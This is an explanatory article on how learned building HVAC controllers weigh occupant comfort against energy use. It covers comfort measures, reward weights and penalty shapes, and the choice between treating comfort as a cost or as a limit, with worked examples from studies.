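# Occupant comfort and energy use in learned building controllers: how objectives are set and trade-offs audited

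## What a building controller does and how comfort and energy are measured

A building controller is software that decides when a building's heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment runs, and how hard. HVAC causes about 15% of global greenhouse gas emissions and costs on the order of a trillion dollars a year in energy, according to *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025), a review of trials in real buildings. Ordinary controllers follow thermostats and timetables. A learned controller uses a policy or building model fitted to data, and it optimises a written objective that usually combines low energy use with a number that stands for comfort. The controller acts on that number and has no access to what the people in the room feel.

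### One control step in a heated office

It is 06:15 on a January morning in an office, a little under two hours before anyone arrives. The designers have divided the floor into zones, each a room or group of rooms that the controller treats as one, usually based on a single temperature sensor. The sensor in one zone reads 17 °C. The setpoint, the temperature that the equipment has to hold, is still at its night value of 16 °C, so the radiator valves are shut. At its next step, the controller reads the sensors, the occupancy timetable and the weather forecast, and raises the setpoint to 21 °C. A local control loop opens the radiator valves, and the zone slowly warms. The controller repeats the cycle fifteen minutes later.

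Several layers of older controls carry out that decision. The simplest is the on/off thermostat, which needs a gap between the temperatures at which it switches on and off. The room temperature therefore swings, by at least 1.1 °C according to design guidance cited by Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*. A proportional-integral (PI) loop does better by moving a valve in proportion to the error between setpoint and measurement. It also adds a term that grows for as long as the error lasts, which removes the small offset that proportional action leaves behind. A schedule changes the setpoint over the day. One test facility in the same review holds 21 °C from 07:00 to 22:00 and lets the zone fall to about 15.5 °C overnight.

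A learned controller can work at different levels of this stack. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish systems that tune an existing loop, systems that replace it, hybrids of two learned methods, and supervisory systems that issue setpoints and schedules while the loops below run unchanged. The office described above has a supervisory controller. In simulation studies, the controller often drives the equipment directly, and results from one arrangement may not apply to the other.

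### Planning ahead and learning by trial

Two methods account for nearly all the controllers discussed here, and both can use the same objective. Write *e* for the energy used in one step, *c* for the discomfort in that step, and *w* for the weight, the number that sets how much discomfort counts against energy. The controller then tries to make the sum of

*e* + *w* × *c*

over all steps as small as possible. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, put both methods into this form so that they could compare them on equal terms. Their test building was a simulated one: a 192 m² house in Brussels with a heat pump and floor heating, from a public set of benchmark buildings called BOPTEST.

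At each step, model predictive control (MPC) takes the latest measurements and a forecast, uses a model of the building to predict how the temperature would respond to different heating plans, and searches for the plan with the lowest sum. It applies only the first step of that plan, then repeats the process. In the Brussels house, the plan covered 24 hours in 96 steps of 15 minutes. The small model linked five temperatures, including those of the room, walls and floor, through six thermal resistances. The researchers fitted it to two weeks of operating data, and over the following two weeks its typical error in room temperature was 0.25 °C.

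Reinforcement learning (RL) does the searching in advance, during training. A policy, here a small neural network, turns the current readings into an action. After each action it receives a reward of −(*e* + *w* × *c*), and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over time. RL can work without an explicit model of the building, but it needs somewhere to try actions that may turn out badly. Liebeskind and colleagues used a simulation, where they trained each network for 1.2 million 15-minute steps, or about 34 years. The trained network takes 22 microseconds to produce an action, compared with roughly four seconds for MPC. Both are fast enough for a 15-minute step.

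Simulation dominates the research on both methods. Of the 2,892 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues counted, only 4% were about trials in real buildings.

### What goes in for discomfort

Unlike energy use, discomfort has no meter, so the designer has to choose a measure of it to use as *c*. The possible measures differ more than one would expect from their shared name.

A wall thermostat mainly measures air temperature, but a person beside a cold window loses heat to the glass by radiation, however warm the air is. Operative temperature accounts for both. *How hot is too hot for people?* (Filingeri and Koch Esteves, 2025) defines it as the average of the air temperature and the mean radiant temperature (roughly, that of the surrounding surfaces), weighted by how readily the body exchanges heat with each. For people sitting in still air, a simple average is a good approximation. With air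 at 22 °C and surfaces at 18 °C, the operative temperature is about 20 °C, while the thermostat shows 22 °C. Benchmarks differ in which temperature they use. The Brussels house reports operative temperature, whereas *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulator for groups of buildings, scores comfort on air temperature.

The comfort band is the temperature range within which the objective counts no discomfort. It usually widens when the building is scheduled to be empty. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) uses the standard version of the Brussels house, which has a band of 21–24 °C during occupied hours and 15–30 °C otherwise.

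The easiest score to compute from a band is the share of time spent outside it, which is among the scores that *CityLearn v2* reports. As Shi and Jones (2026) point out in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, such a score does not separate a shallow excursion from a deep one. They prefer kelvin-hours (Kh), which multiply the distance outside the band by the time spent there. (A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius.) If *L* and *U* are the lower and upper edges of the band and *T* is the temperature, then

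*c* = max(0, *L* − *T*) + max(0, *T* − *U*)

and the kelvin-hours for a day are the sum of *c* over all steps, times the length of a step in hours. At most one of the two terms is above zero at any moment, since a room cannot be too cold and too warm at once.

Here is the calculation for the January office on a day when the heating starts too late and the afternoon sun then makes the room too warm. People are in from 08:00 to 18:00, the band is the one just given, and the temperatures are invented and constant within each period.

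| Period | Temperature | Comfort band | Distance outside | Kelvin-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–08:00 | 17 °C | 15–30 °C | 0 K | 0 |
| 08:00–09:00 | 19 °C | 21–24 °C | 2 K | 2.0 |
| 09:00–10:00 | 20.5 °C | 21–24 °C | 0.5 K | 0.5 |
| 10:00–14:00 | 22 °C | 21–24 °C | 0 K | 0 |
| 14:00–16:00 | 24.5 °C | 21–24 °C | 0.5 K | 1.0 |
| 16:00–18:00 | 23.5 °C | 21–24 °C | 0 K | 0 |
| 18:00–24:00 | 20 °C | 15–30 °C | 0 K | 0 |
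| **Whole day** | | | | **3.5** |

The day scores 3.5 Kh, with 40% of occupied time outside the band. Four hours at a tenth of a degree too cold would also give 40%, but only 0.4 Kh, and few people would notice them. However, kelvin-hours don't distinguish the day in the table from a single hour at 17.5 °C, which also scores 3.5 Kh but is a different experience. The timetable matters even more than the formula. A cleaner who works from 06:00 to 08:00 at 17 °C adds nothing to the score, because the timetable treats those hours as unoccupied. If the occupied band applied around the clock, the same temperatures would score 41.5 Kh.

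Measuring discomfort in kelvin-hours also makes the weight *w* interpretable. Extra heating improves the objective whenever the energy it uses is less than *w* times the discomfort it removes, so *w* is an exchange rate between energy and discomfort, and its size depends on the units of both. The scaling that Liebeskind and colleagues chose implies that, at *w* = 1, one kelvin-hour of discomfort counts as much as about 4 kWh of electricity for the whole house. In a paper with a different scaling, the same *w* could equate a kelvin-hour with a hundred times more or less electricity.

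### Predicted votes and the weather outside

A temperature band treats 21 °C as comfortable whether someone is wearing a jumper or a T-shirt. The predicted mean vote (PMV) accounts for clothing, along with air temperature, mean radiant temperature, air speed, humidity and physical activity. It estimates the average vote of a large group of people on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). The Danish engineer P. O. Fanger built it from the body's heat balance and experiments in climate chambers. *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), the current edition of ISO 7730, specifies the calculation.

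In an example from Filingeri and Koch Esteves, the model rates an operative temperature of 26 °C as "neutral" and 27 °C as "slightly warm", which is outside the American comfort standard, ASHRAE 55. The example assumes a healthy young adult sitting quietly in trousers and a long-sleeved shirt, at 50% humidity and with almost no air movement.

A second formula turns the vote into the predicted percentage of people dissatisfied (PPD). In the form that *Association of thermal perceptions, metabolic rate, clothing, and local skin temperature* reproduces, it reads

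PPD = 100 − 95 × exp(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²)

This gives 5% at a vote of 0, about 10% at ±0.5 and about 26% at ±1. No setting of the controls can bring the predicted figure below 5%.

A controller rarely has all the inputs it needs to calculate PMV. A building may measure temperature and humidity, but it rarely has sensors for clothing or activity, so someone assumes fixed values for them. This is one reason Shi and Jones chose kelvin-hours, which need only the temperature and the band. PMV also describes the body as a whole, so draughts, cold floors and a hot ceiling over a cold floor need separate checks, which ISO provides. The 2025 edition of the ISO standard dropped its section on long-term evaluation, so a designer who wants to add up votes over a season has to find a rule elsewhere. A separate problem is that the computed vote may not match the votes of real occupants well.

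The adaptive model instead assumes that occupants open windows, change clothes and get used to the season, so the temperature they find acceptable changes with the weather. ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment*, a draft technical report on adaptive methods that shares its main title with the standard, gives the general form as a straight line: neutral indoor temperature = *a* × outdoor temperature + *b*, where the outdoor temperature is an average over recent days or weeks. The ASHRAE version has *a* = 0.31 and *b* = 17.8 °C. With an outdoor average of 20 °C, the neutral temperature is 24.0 °C. The worked example in pythermalcomfort's *Models*, the documentation of a free software package for such calculations, gives 20.5 to 27.5 °C as the range that 80% of occupants should accept in this case.

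The ASHRAE version of that seven-degree range applies only where no heating or cooling system is running, where occupants can open windows and adjust their clothing, and where the outdoor average is between 10 and 33.5 °C. The January office fails the first condition and probably the last. A designer who uses the range to save energy in an air-conditioned building may still get good results, but cannot cite the standard in support.

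### Proxies and the trade-off frontier

All these measures are proxy objectives, which are measurable quantities that a controller optimises in place of its owners' actual goal of keeping people comfortable and well. PMV replaces that goal with the average vote of an imagined group, a comfort band replaces the vote with a temperature range, and the reading from a single wall sensor is then used for the whole zone. Each replacement makes the calculation easier but captures less of the owners' goal, as with the cleaner at 17 °C. None of these measures accounts for stale air.

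Once a designer has picked a proxy for comfort, a simple chart can show how it trades off against energy use. The horizontal axis shows discomfort in kelvin-hours, the vertical axis shows energy, and each point is one run of a controller. Points lower on the chart use less energy, and points further left have less discomfort. The trade-off frontier is the set of points from which energy cannot fall unless discomfort rises.

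In the Brussels house, the frontier steepens as discomfort falls, so the last kelvin-hours of discomfort take by far the most energy to remove. At the far right of the frontier, the heating is off, energy use is zero and discomfort averages 2,390 kelvin-hours over two weeks. Liebeskind and colleagues found that for weights between about 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding each kelvin-hour took between 0.0004 and 0.003 kWh per square metre, or at most 0.6 kWh for the house. Between weights of 0.375 and 2, it took as much as 0.034 kWh per square metre, or 6.5 kWh for the house.

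The ordinary PI controller in the same house was not on the frontier. It used 2.50 kWh per square metre and left 59 Kh of discomfort, about half of it within two hours of a change in the comfort band, because it had no forecast and could not warm the house in advance. MPC at *w* = 2 used 2.16 kWh and left 6.5 Kh. A better controller can therefore cut both energy use and discomfort until it reaches the frontier, where any further energy saving reduces comfort. An energy figure alone, such as "14% less energy", doesn't show whether the saving came from better control or reduced comfort. The frontier is also specific to the building, the period of weather and the comfort measure, so using PMV instead of kelvin-hours moves the points.

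### Three views of where comfort belongs

People who design these systems disagree about how to use the frontier. Some weigh discomfort against energy use. The designer sets the weight *w*, and the controller accepts a cool hour whenever the energy saved counts for more than the discomfort. Others treat comfort as a limit, so the controller must stay inside the comfort band and can save energy only within it. This limit can be hard, meaning the controller must keep it, or soft, meaning the controller may break it but incurs a penalty. A soft limit is therefore close to a weight. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) addresses the choice between weights and limits in its title, where "scalarized" means combined into a single number using a weight.

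The third view is that the people in the building should define comfort, because bands and predicted votes describe a typical person. *Personal comfort models based on a 6‐month experiment using environmental parameters* cites a survey of 90,000 occupants in North America in which about 40% were dissatisfied with their thermal environment. Occupants can define comfort through their own votes, models fitted to individuals, or overrides, which are occupants' changes to the controller's setpoint.

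The view that discomfort should be weighed against energy use and the view that temperature should be kept within a fixed band disagree on whether saved energy can ever make up for an hour in the cold. They also disagree on whether it is safer to get the weight wrong or the band wrong. The third view differs from both on who should choose the weight or the band, and it must deal with the fact that two people who share a zone share its temperature but may want different ones. Some of these disagreements are about values, and no experiment will settle them. Much of the rest is empirical: how much more energy a strict limit uses than a high penalty on discomfort, whether computed comfort matches what occupants report, and whether the savings measured in real buildings came from better control or from colder rooms.

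## The case for putting a price on discomfort

In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, equipped a former schoolhouse near Boulder with more than 75 sensors and a computer that could operate its furnace, water heater, lights and fans. He wanted the house to program itself by observing its inhabitants. Mozer points out in *The Neural Network House* (1998) that either comfort or energy savings would have been easy to achieve alone, because a constant 70 °F (21 °C) keeps people content and switching everything off saves the most energy. To pursue both at once, he needed a common unit, so he expressed discomfort and energy use in dollars.

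Energy already has a price in dollars. Discomfort, which Mozer called "misery", does not, so Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, in *The Neurothermostat* (1997), derived one from lost productivity. They took the hours of work that a person would lose over a full day in a house 5 °C colder than desired and multiplied them by the person's hourly wage. Call the result α. Each hour that someone spends in the house at temperature *T* then costs

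(α / 24) × max(0, |*T* − 22.5| − 1)² / 25

dollars. The first degree on either side of 22.5 °C is free, and beyond it the cost grows with the square of the distance. An empty house costs nothing at any temperature.

Mozer and colleagues used a wage of $28 an hour and a loss of one to three hours. With a one-hour loss, α is $28, so an hour at one degree beyond the free margin costs 4.7 cents and an hour at five degrees beyond it costs $1.17. The furnace burned 71 cents' worth of gas an hour, so it was worth running for up to about four minutes to prevent the one-degree hour and up to 98 minutes to prevent the five-degree hour. The controller was a form of MPC that planned two hours ahead. The researchers knew of no earlier work that had combined the costs of energy and comfort in this way.

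They tested it in simulation, using eight months of records of when the house's one resident was at home. The controller's combined cost of energy and misery was $6.77 a day, against $7.85 for a thermostat fixed at 22.5 °C and $8.12 for one that lowered the temperature on a timetable. When the researchers tripled the assumed productivity loss, the controller's total rose only to $7.05, while the timetable's rose to $9.74. The simulated resident's discomfort followed the same formula that the controller was minimising, so the test supports the planning method but doesn't show whether $28 was the right figure. A lower total is also not the same as a lower gas bill, since, as Mozer and colleagues remark, one could "simply shut off the furnace" to reduce the bill.

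### What a single sum offers

The main argument for putting a price on discomfort is that every building already has an implicit one, and a weighted sum requires the designer to state it. In the thermal model of Mozer's house, keeping the rooms one degree warmer takes about 0.75 kW of heat, which cost 1.5 cents an hour at the gas price of the time. A landlord who turned that thermostat down from 22 °C to 21 °C would have implicitly decided that the degree was worth less than 1.5 cents an hour to everyone inside.

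A weighted sum also lets a controller choose a plan when none can meet a strict limit. Suppose that at 07:45 the January office is still at 17 °C and its radiators cannot bring it to 21 °C by eight o'clock. No plan keeps the room inside the comfort band, so a controller with a strict limit cannot choose one unless someone has written a separate rule for such cases. With a weighted sum, it can still rank the plans and pick the least bad. Liebeskind and colleagues ran into this problem in the Brussels house, where some test runs began outside the band and the building had no cooling.

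A penalty that grows with distance from the comfort band also helps RL training, because every tenth of a degree closer to the band improves the score. A new policy acts almost at random, and a reward that only records whether the room is inside the band gives the same score at 15 °C as at 19 °C, so the policy can't learn from it that 19 °C is closer. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) chose a linear penalty for this reason in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*.

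Finally, designers can use the weight to choose a point on the trade-off frontier. Raising it moves a controller towards more comfort and more energy use, as it did across the twelve weights that Liebeskind and colleagues tried.

### The standard reward and its constants

Most RL studies no longer use dollars. A typical example is the default reward in the open-source testbed that Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues (2024), in *Sinergym*, describe, which connects learned controllers to the building simulator EnergyPlus. At each step the reward is

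−*ω* × *λ*ₚ × *P* − (1 − *ω*) × *λ*ₜ × *d*

where *P* is power in watts and *d* is the number of degrees outside the comfort band. The weight *ω* is energy's share, which leaves 1 − *ω* for comfort. The two scaling constants, *λ*ₚ and *λ*ₜ, are there because power runs to thousands of watts while *d* is usually a few degrees, and without them the energy term would swamp the other.

An earlier edition of the documentation page Sinergym's *Rewards* gives the defaults as *ω* = 0.5, *λ*ₚ = 0.0001 per watt and *λ*ₜ = 1 per degree, and the Sinergym code reference has the same values. The page describes both constants as a means of "removing dimensions", which sounds like bookkeeping, but together with the weight they fix the price of discomfort:

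- One degree outside the band costs 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5.
- Ten kilowatts cost 0.5 × 0.0001 × 10,000 = 0.5.

With "equal" weights, the controller should use up to 10 kW of extra power to avoid one degree of discomfort, or 10 kWh to avoid one kelvin-hour. In general, the limit is (1 − *ω*)*λ*ₜ / (*ω**λ*ₚ) watts per degree, which is 30 kW per degree at *ω* = 0.25 and 3.3 kW per degree at *ω* = 0.75.

Whether 10 kW per degree is generous depends on the building, so giving comfort and energy "equal" weight can lead to opposite results. Heat loss is roughly proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, so each extra degree takes about the same power to maintain. Mozer's house needs 0.75 kW per degree. If electric heaters supplied it, the default price would be about thirteen times the power needed, and the controller would hardly ever let the house leave the comfort band.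 A large building with a single temperature reading might need 15 kW of electricity per degree. That is more than the 10 kW at which the reward values a degree, so over a long winter the best policy would be to leave the heating off, however cold the rooms became.

The current edition of Sinergym's *Rewards* gives no default values and warns users to adjust the constants for each building. Its formula for the comfort term also needs care, because it adds the distances from the upper and lower limits without setting either to zero inside the band. Programmed literally, the formula would give a fixed penalty inside the band and add two units for each degree outside it, which doubles the penalty per degree.

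Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, used the default reward for a simulated office and a simulated data centre. They describe *ω* = 0.5 as seeking "a complete balance", assuming the scaling is precise, but they chose the scaling factors empirically, so there is little reason to regard 0.5 as neutral. When they varied comfort's share from 25% to 100%, comfort violations fell most between 25% and 50%. In the office in a hot climate, shares of 95%, 97% and 99% gave nearly the same result as 100% because the equipment had reached its limit. In a cool climate, the office became more comfortable with hardly any extra energy use. A badly chosen weight therefore does a lot of harm in some ranges and very little in others, and designers can identify these ranges by testing several weights.

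The penalty per degree is usually the same for every zone, regardless of how many people are in it. Ziadi and colleagues added up the penalties for eight zones in simulated Moroccan houses, with a comfort band of 20–26 °C. One of their two learned controllers, trained with an algorithm called SAC, used 27.6% less energy over the year than a rule-based controller. It also did better on comfort by one measure, with at least one zone outside the band 37.8% of the time, compared with 46.6% under the rules. But Zone 6, where up to eight people share 16 m², accumulated 10,713 kelvin-hours outside the band. Since Zone 6 can have been outside the band for at most 37.8% of the year, it was off by at least 3.2 K on average during those hours. The researchers attributed this to body heat that the controller failed to anticipate. The reward did not counter the problem, because it applied the same penalty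 per degree in Zone 6 as in a room for three.

The other controller, trained with an algorithm called PPO, saved only 2.4% of the energy and had violations 15.4% of the time, even though its reward had the same form. How closely a controller follows the preference set by a weight depends on its training.

### What each shape of penalty rewards

Under the standard reward, each degree outside the comfort band adds the same penalty. Designers have used other penalty shapes, and the choice of shape affects behaviour as much as the weight does. The table compares six of them for a cold room with a band of 21–24 °C. The numbers are illustrative, and each penalty is scaled to equal 1 at 20 °C. The last column compares two mornings that both have four kelvin-hours of discomfort. One has four hours at 20 °C, and the other has one hour at 17 °C and the rest at 22.5 °C.

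| Penalty | 21 °C | 20 °C | 19 °C | 17 °C | Cheaper morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | One hour at 17 °C |
| Linear | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | No difference |
| Squared | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | Four hours at 20 °C |
| Exponential | 0 | 1 | 3.7 | 31 | Four hours at 20 °C |
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | One hour at 17 °C |
| PPD above 10% | 0 | 1 | 2.4 | 6.1 | Four hours at 20 °C |

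A step penalty adds a fixed amount whenever the temperature is outside the comfort band, however far outside it is. *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) uses one for cars and, unusually, states the trade-off explicitly, treating a 1% improvement in comfort as worth 300 W. This kind of penalty rewards time inside the band, but once a room is outside it and cannot return soon, the controller has no reason to stop the room getting even colder.

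A linear penalty encourages the controller to keep temperatures at the edge of the band, where energy use is lowest without incurring a penalty. In the data centre that Manjavacas and colleagues simulated, one learned controller kept temperatures close to the upper limit and often exceeded it in hot weather, but by less than 0.7 °C. A linear penalty also tends to produce all-or-nothing control, as in the large building above, because each degree outside the band adds a roughly constant penalty and takes a roughly constant amount of energy to correct.

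A squared penalty allows a compromise in between. For Mozer's house, occupied around the clock, the lowest-cost steady temperature is 0.16 °C below the free margin, where slightly more heating would cost as much as the discomfort it prevents. An exponential penalty is even higher for large deviations but low for small ones. Sinergym offers one as an alternative, but Manjavacas and colleagues avoided it because they thought it would bias the results towards comfort.

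The Gaussian penalty follows a bell curve around one preferred temperature, here 22.5 °C with a width of 1.5 °C. It already applies at 21 °C, so the controller spends energy to stay near the middle of the band. The penalty levels off far from the target, so warming a room from 17 °C to 19 °C reduces it by less than a tenth. A controller may therefore leave the coldest rooms unheated, and a learner that starts in one gets very little signal.

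In the last row, the charge applies to the predicted percentage of people dissatisfied (PPD) above a threshold of 10%. The calculation assumes that 22.5 °C is neutral and that each degree moves the predicted vote by a third of a point. Near the threshold, the charge grows faster than the temperature error, which protects people from larger deviations. But PPD cannot exceed 100%, so this curve also flattens in extreme cold.

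Of the six shapes, only the linear one is neutral between a long mild discomfort and a short severe one. Each of the others weights one more heavily, and occupants might well have views about which is worse.

### Nobody asked the occupants

Some of those occupants might object that they never agreed to any exchange rate between energy and comfort. Defenders of the weighted sum can reply that nobody asked occupants about the 21–24 °C band either, and that an explicit rate at least gives them something to dispute. This reply works only if the designer publishes the rate in a form that people can understand, such as "ten kilowatt-hours per kelvin-hour" rather than "*ω* = 0.5".

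In practice, the price put on discomfort mostly comes from trial and error. Liebeskind and colleagues report that Togashi's 2025 review, *Reward function design in reinforcement learning for HVAC Control*, covered 79 studies and found 68 reward structures, with weights chosen by trial. This means that someone, normally the researcher, ran the controller and adjusted the weight until the results seemed acceptable. Mendialdua and Garay Martínez see a gap in how to create a reward that works beyond a single scenario. *Development of a Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2021), on a large office building, introduces its weights as a way to reflect "stakeholder requirements" but then treats the comfort weight as a hyperparameter, a setting to tune along with other training details. A review of trials in real buildings, *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization*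 (2025), concludes that these systems lack a systematic ethical analysis.

Some rewards let the price of discomfort vary. The office reward just mentioned multiplies energy by the current electricity tariff, so when the tariff doubles, a degree of discomfort justifies half as much electricity. One of Sinergym's rewards, as described in the earlier documentation, weights comfort and energy equally from 9:00 to 19:00 and ignores comfort at other times. In *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025) use weights that depend on the outdoor temperature.

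The weight on discomfort has good reason to vary with the weather, since the same weight can produce very different indoor conditions in January and in April. But that doesn't settle whether the weight should rise or fall when it gets colder. Heating demand is highest on the coldest days, which might justify accepting cooler rooms, but a cold room is also hardest to bear on those days. The designer who picks the direction makes this choice for the occupants, and a formula is harder to question than a single number.

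Other methods learn the coefficient. Sinergym can rescale both terms during training using a moving average of the largest penalties, so the designer doesn't have to choose *λ*ₚ and *λ*ₜ. The weight on a degree of discomfort then depends on how bad conditions were in the simulation. Constrained RL can adjust the weight automatically until discomfort meets a target, but someone has to set that target first, which makes comfort a limit.

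Money values are easy to understand, and they show most clearly whose interests the price reflects. In Mozer's productivity formula, the price of misery is proportional to the wage, so someone who earns $14 an hour gets half the protection of someone who earns $28, and a retired person with no wage gets none. In an office, discomfort would count only as far as it slowed people's work. The formula also needs a figure for the hours lost, for which Mozer and colleagues simply tried values from one to three.

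Mozer's second method, the closest to asking the inhabitants directly, adjusts the conversion from misery to dollars over several months according to how much they are willing to pay for gas and electricity. The system also treated manual adjustments as evidence of discomfort. Its lighting controller occasionally tried a dimmer setting than the one it had learned, and came to use that setting if nobody complained. This is a reasonable way to find a price in a home, although it cannot distinguish a family that can't afford more gas from one that doesn't mind the cold. In an office the employer pays the bill, so the same method would measure what the employer is willing to pay for the occupants' warmth.

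## The case for treating comfort as a limit

If a lease states the temperature, tenants' warmth doesn't depend on what someone else would pay for it. The General Services Administration (GSA) rents offices for the US government, and its standard lease of February 2026 requires landlords to keep them at 72 °F ± 3 °F (20.6–23.9 °C) in the heating season and 75 °F ± 3 °F (22.2–25.6 °C) in the cooling season. The requirement applies throughout working hours, "regardless of outside temperatures". At other times, saving energy comes first, so the landlord must set the heating no higher than 55 °F (12.8 °C) and may run the cooling only to get the rooms ready for the next working day.

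A controller that follows this approach makes the sum of *e* as small as possible while keeping

*L* ≤ *T* ≤ *U*

at every step, with no weight *w*. A rise in the price of electricity leaves the band where it is, and the controller looks for cheaper ways to stay inside it. This matters most where one person pays for the energy and another sits in the room, because a weighted sum lets the first person's saving make up for the second person's cold morning.

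A limit in degrees is also easy to check. Anyone with a thermometer can show that an office is at 19 °C when the lease requires 20.6 °C. A lease inspection checklist in SafetyCulture's public library includes an item on whether actual temperatures meet the lease requirements. A comfort weight is harder to check, because a tenant would need the controller's code, the units of each term and the scaling constants to show that it is too low.

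The GSA lease even covers the cleaner who worked at 17 °C in the January office, because it requires cleaning during normal hours, when the temperature limits apply. But it also requires landlords to lock the thermostats, so occupants who find 69 °F too cold can't turn up the heating themselves.

Many limits allow exceptions. *Overheating risk in new dwellings*, from Ireland's energy authority, SEAI, uses a British rule that allows living rooms and bedrooms to be 1 °C or more above the comfort limit for up to 3% of occupied summer hours. Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2024), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control*, take a 5% allowance from the European standard EN 15251 and note that designers and clients should agree on the figure before design begins.

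### Slack and exact penalties

MPC can apply a limit directly to the temperatures in its plan. To keep the search from failing when no plan stays inside the band, designers usually add a slack variable *s*, the number of degrees by which the plan may miss the band at a given step:

*L* − *s* ≤ *T* ≤ *U* + *s*, with *s* ≥ 0

The controller then minimises the sum of *e* + *ρ* × *s*, where *ρ* is the penalty for each degree of slack.

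With a small *ρ*, this is the weighted sum again. When *ρ* is above a certain threshold, the controller uses slack only if it has no alternative. In Mozer's house, each degree takes about 0.75 kW of heat to maintain, so an hour at one degree below the band saves about 0.75 kWh. The controller therefore lets the room cool if *ρ* is 0.5 kWh per kelvin-hour. If *ρ* is 1 or 1,000, it makes the same plan, which keeps the room in the band. Control engineers call this an exact penalty, and they call the threshold the shadow price of the limit.

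A squared penalty, such as Mozer's, is never exact, because the first hundredth of a degree outside the band adds almost nothing to it.

With an exact penalty, the designer only has to make the weight large enough. Liebeskind and colleagues used a weight of 1,000 in the Brussels house, where energy use differed by just 0.7% between weights of 100 and 1,000. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* adds that the shadow price varies with the building and climate, so a moderate weight that protects comfort in one building may fail in another, whereas a limit of 21 °C needs no retuning.

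### Chance constraints

MPC applies the limit only to the temperatures its model predicts. Models and forecasts are always somewhat wrong, so a room the controller plans to keep at the edge of the band will often end up outside it. A chance constraint requires the temperature to stay inside the band with a stated probability, such as 95%, so the controller plans for a narrower band. If its prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 K, it has to aim about 0.5 K above the lower edge to have a 95% chance of staying above it. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) applies a method of this kind to a simulated four-room building and guarantees the probability in operation as well as in the plan.

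These constraints usually limit how often a room may be outside the band, but not how far. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2013) justifies occasional violations on the grounds that they happen "without major harm to the system". This justification does not consider the building's occupants.

Shi and colleagues argue that the method tends to be too cautious and requires engineers to know how prediction errors are distributed, which they rarely do. Their own controller tracks how often the room has actually been outside the band and adjusts its safety margin to match a target share. If the room uses up its allowed time outside the band, or leaves a wider range such as 15–30 °C, the building's ordinary controller takes over. Shi and colleagues' controller left ventilation to the existing controls, so fresh air remained a separate requirement.

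The controller was tested in the Polydome, a 200-seat lecture hall in Lausanne, with a target of 5% of the time outside the hall's 21–25 °C band. Over six summer days, the hall was outside the band exactly 5% of the time and used 20.5% less energy per hour than it did under its ordinary controller on four days with similar weather. The ordinary controller had always kept the hall within the band, but it cooled the hall to 23 °C, so part of the saving probably came from a warmer room.

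The same target can also allow very different amounts of discomfort. In three simulated buildings, a 5% target led to 0.03, 0.88 and 0.65 kelvin-hours (Kh) of discomfort.

### Limits for a learner

An RL policy makes no plan that the controller could check against the band, so designers often build the limit into training. They set up a constrained Markov decision process, in which the policy maximises its reward, here −*e*, while its expected total discomfort has to stay at or below a bound *d*. The algorithm enforces the bound with a Lagrange multiplier *λ*, a weight that it adjusts as it goes. It trains the policy on −*e* − *λ* × *c* and regularly updates the multiplier:

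*λ* ← *λ* + *η* × (*J* − *d*)

*J* is the current estimate of total discomfort, and *η* sets the size of each adjustment. The algorithm keeps the weight *λ* between zero and a ceiling, raising it when discomfort exceeds the bound and lowering it when discomfort is below the bound.

The bound applies to an average over the training conditions, not to every hour. If *d* is one kelvin-hour a day, a policy can keep the rooms inside the band for 29 days, leave them 3 K below it for ten hours on the thirtieth, and still meet the limit.

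Setting *d* to zero should close this loophole, but it only works if zero discomfort is possible. In the Brussels house, some runs began outside the band, so *J* could never reach zero. Liebeskind and colleagues report that the multiplier rose to its ceiling of 100 in all ten runs. The ceiling, a technical setting, then determined the weight given to discomfort. A positive bound can also be too tight. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, the multiplier rose throughout training, to 50 in one run and 61 in another, because discomfort fell below the bound only in training rounds when the building was almost empty.

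### Correcting the learner's actions

Designers can also leave the learner unchanged and put a safety layer between it and the equipment. One version, called projection, uses a building model to predict the result of each action. If the model predicts a temperature outside the comfort band, the layer substitutes the closest action that would keep the room within it.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines an ideal filter that intervenes only when an action would take the system out of its safe set, the states from which it can still avoid a violation indefinitely. For a building, this set can be smaller than the comfort band. Floor heating takes hours to respond, so a room at 21.1 °C on a freezing evening may be inside the band but already certain to leave it. The filter therefore has to act while the temperature is still within the band, which requires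 a good model or a generous margin.

Simpler layers need no model. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a trial in an occupied house where a fixed rule prohibited setpoints below 17 °C for both controllers. The rule protects residents from a badly malfunctioning policy, but it does little for everyday comfort because 17 °C is four degrees below the band used for the January office.

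"Safe" in a paper's title may refer to something other than comfort. The filter in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) ensures that a building delivers the energy flexibility requested of it. Room temperature only helps to set the filter's tolerance.

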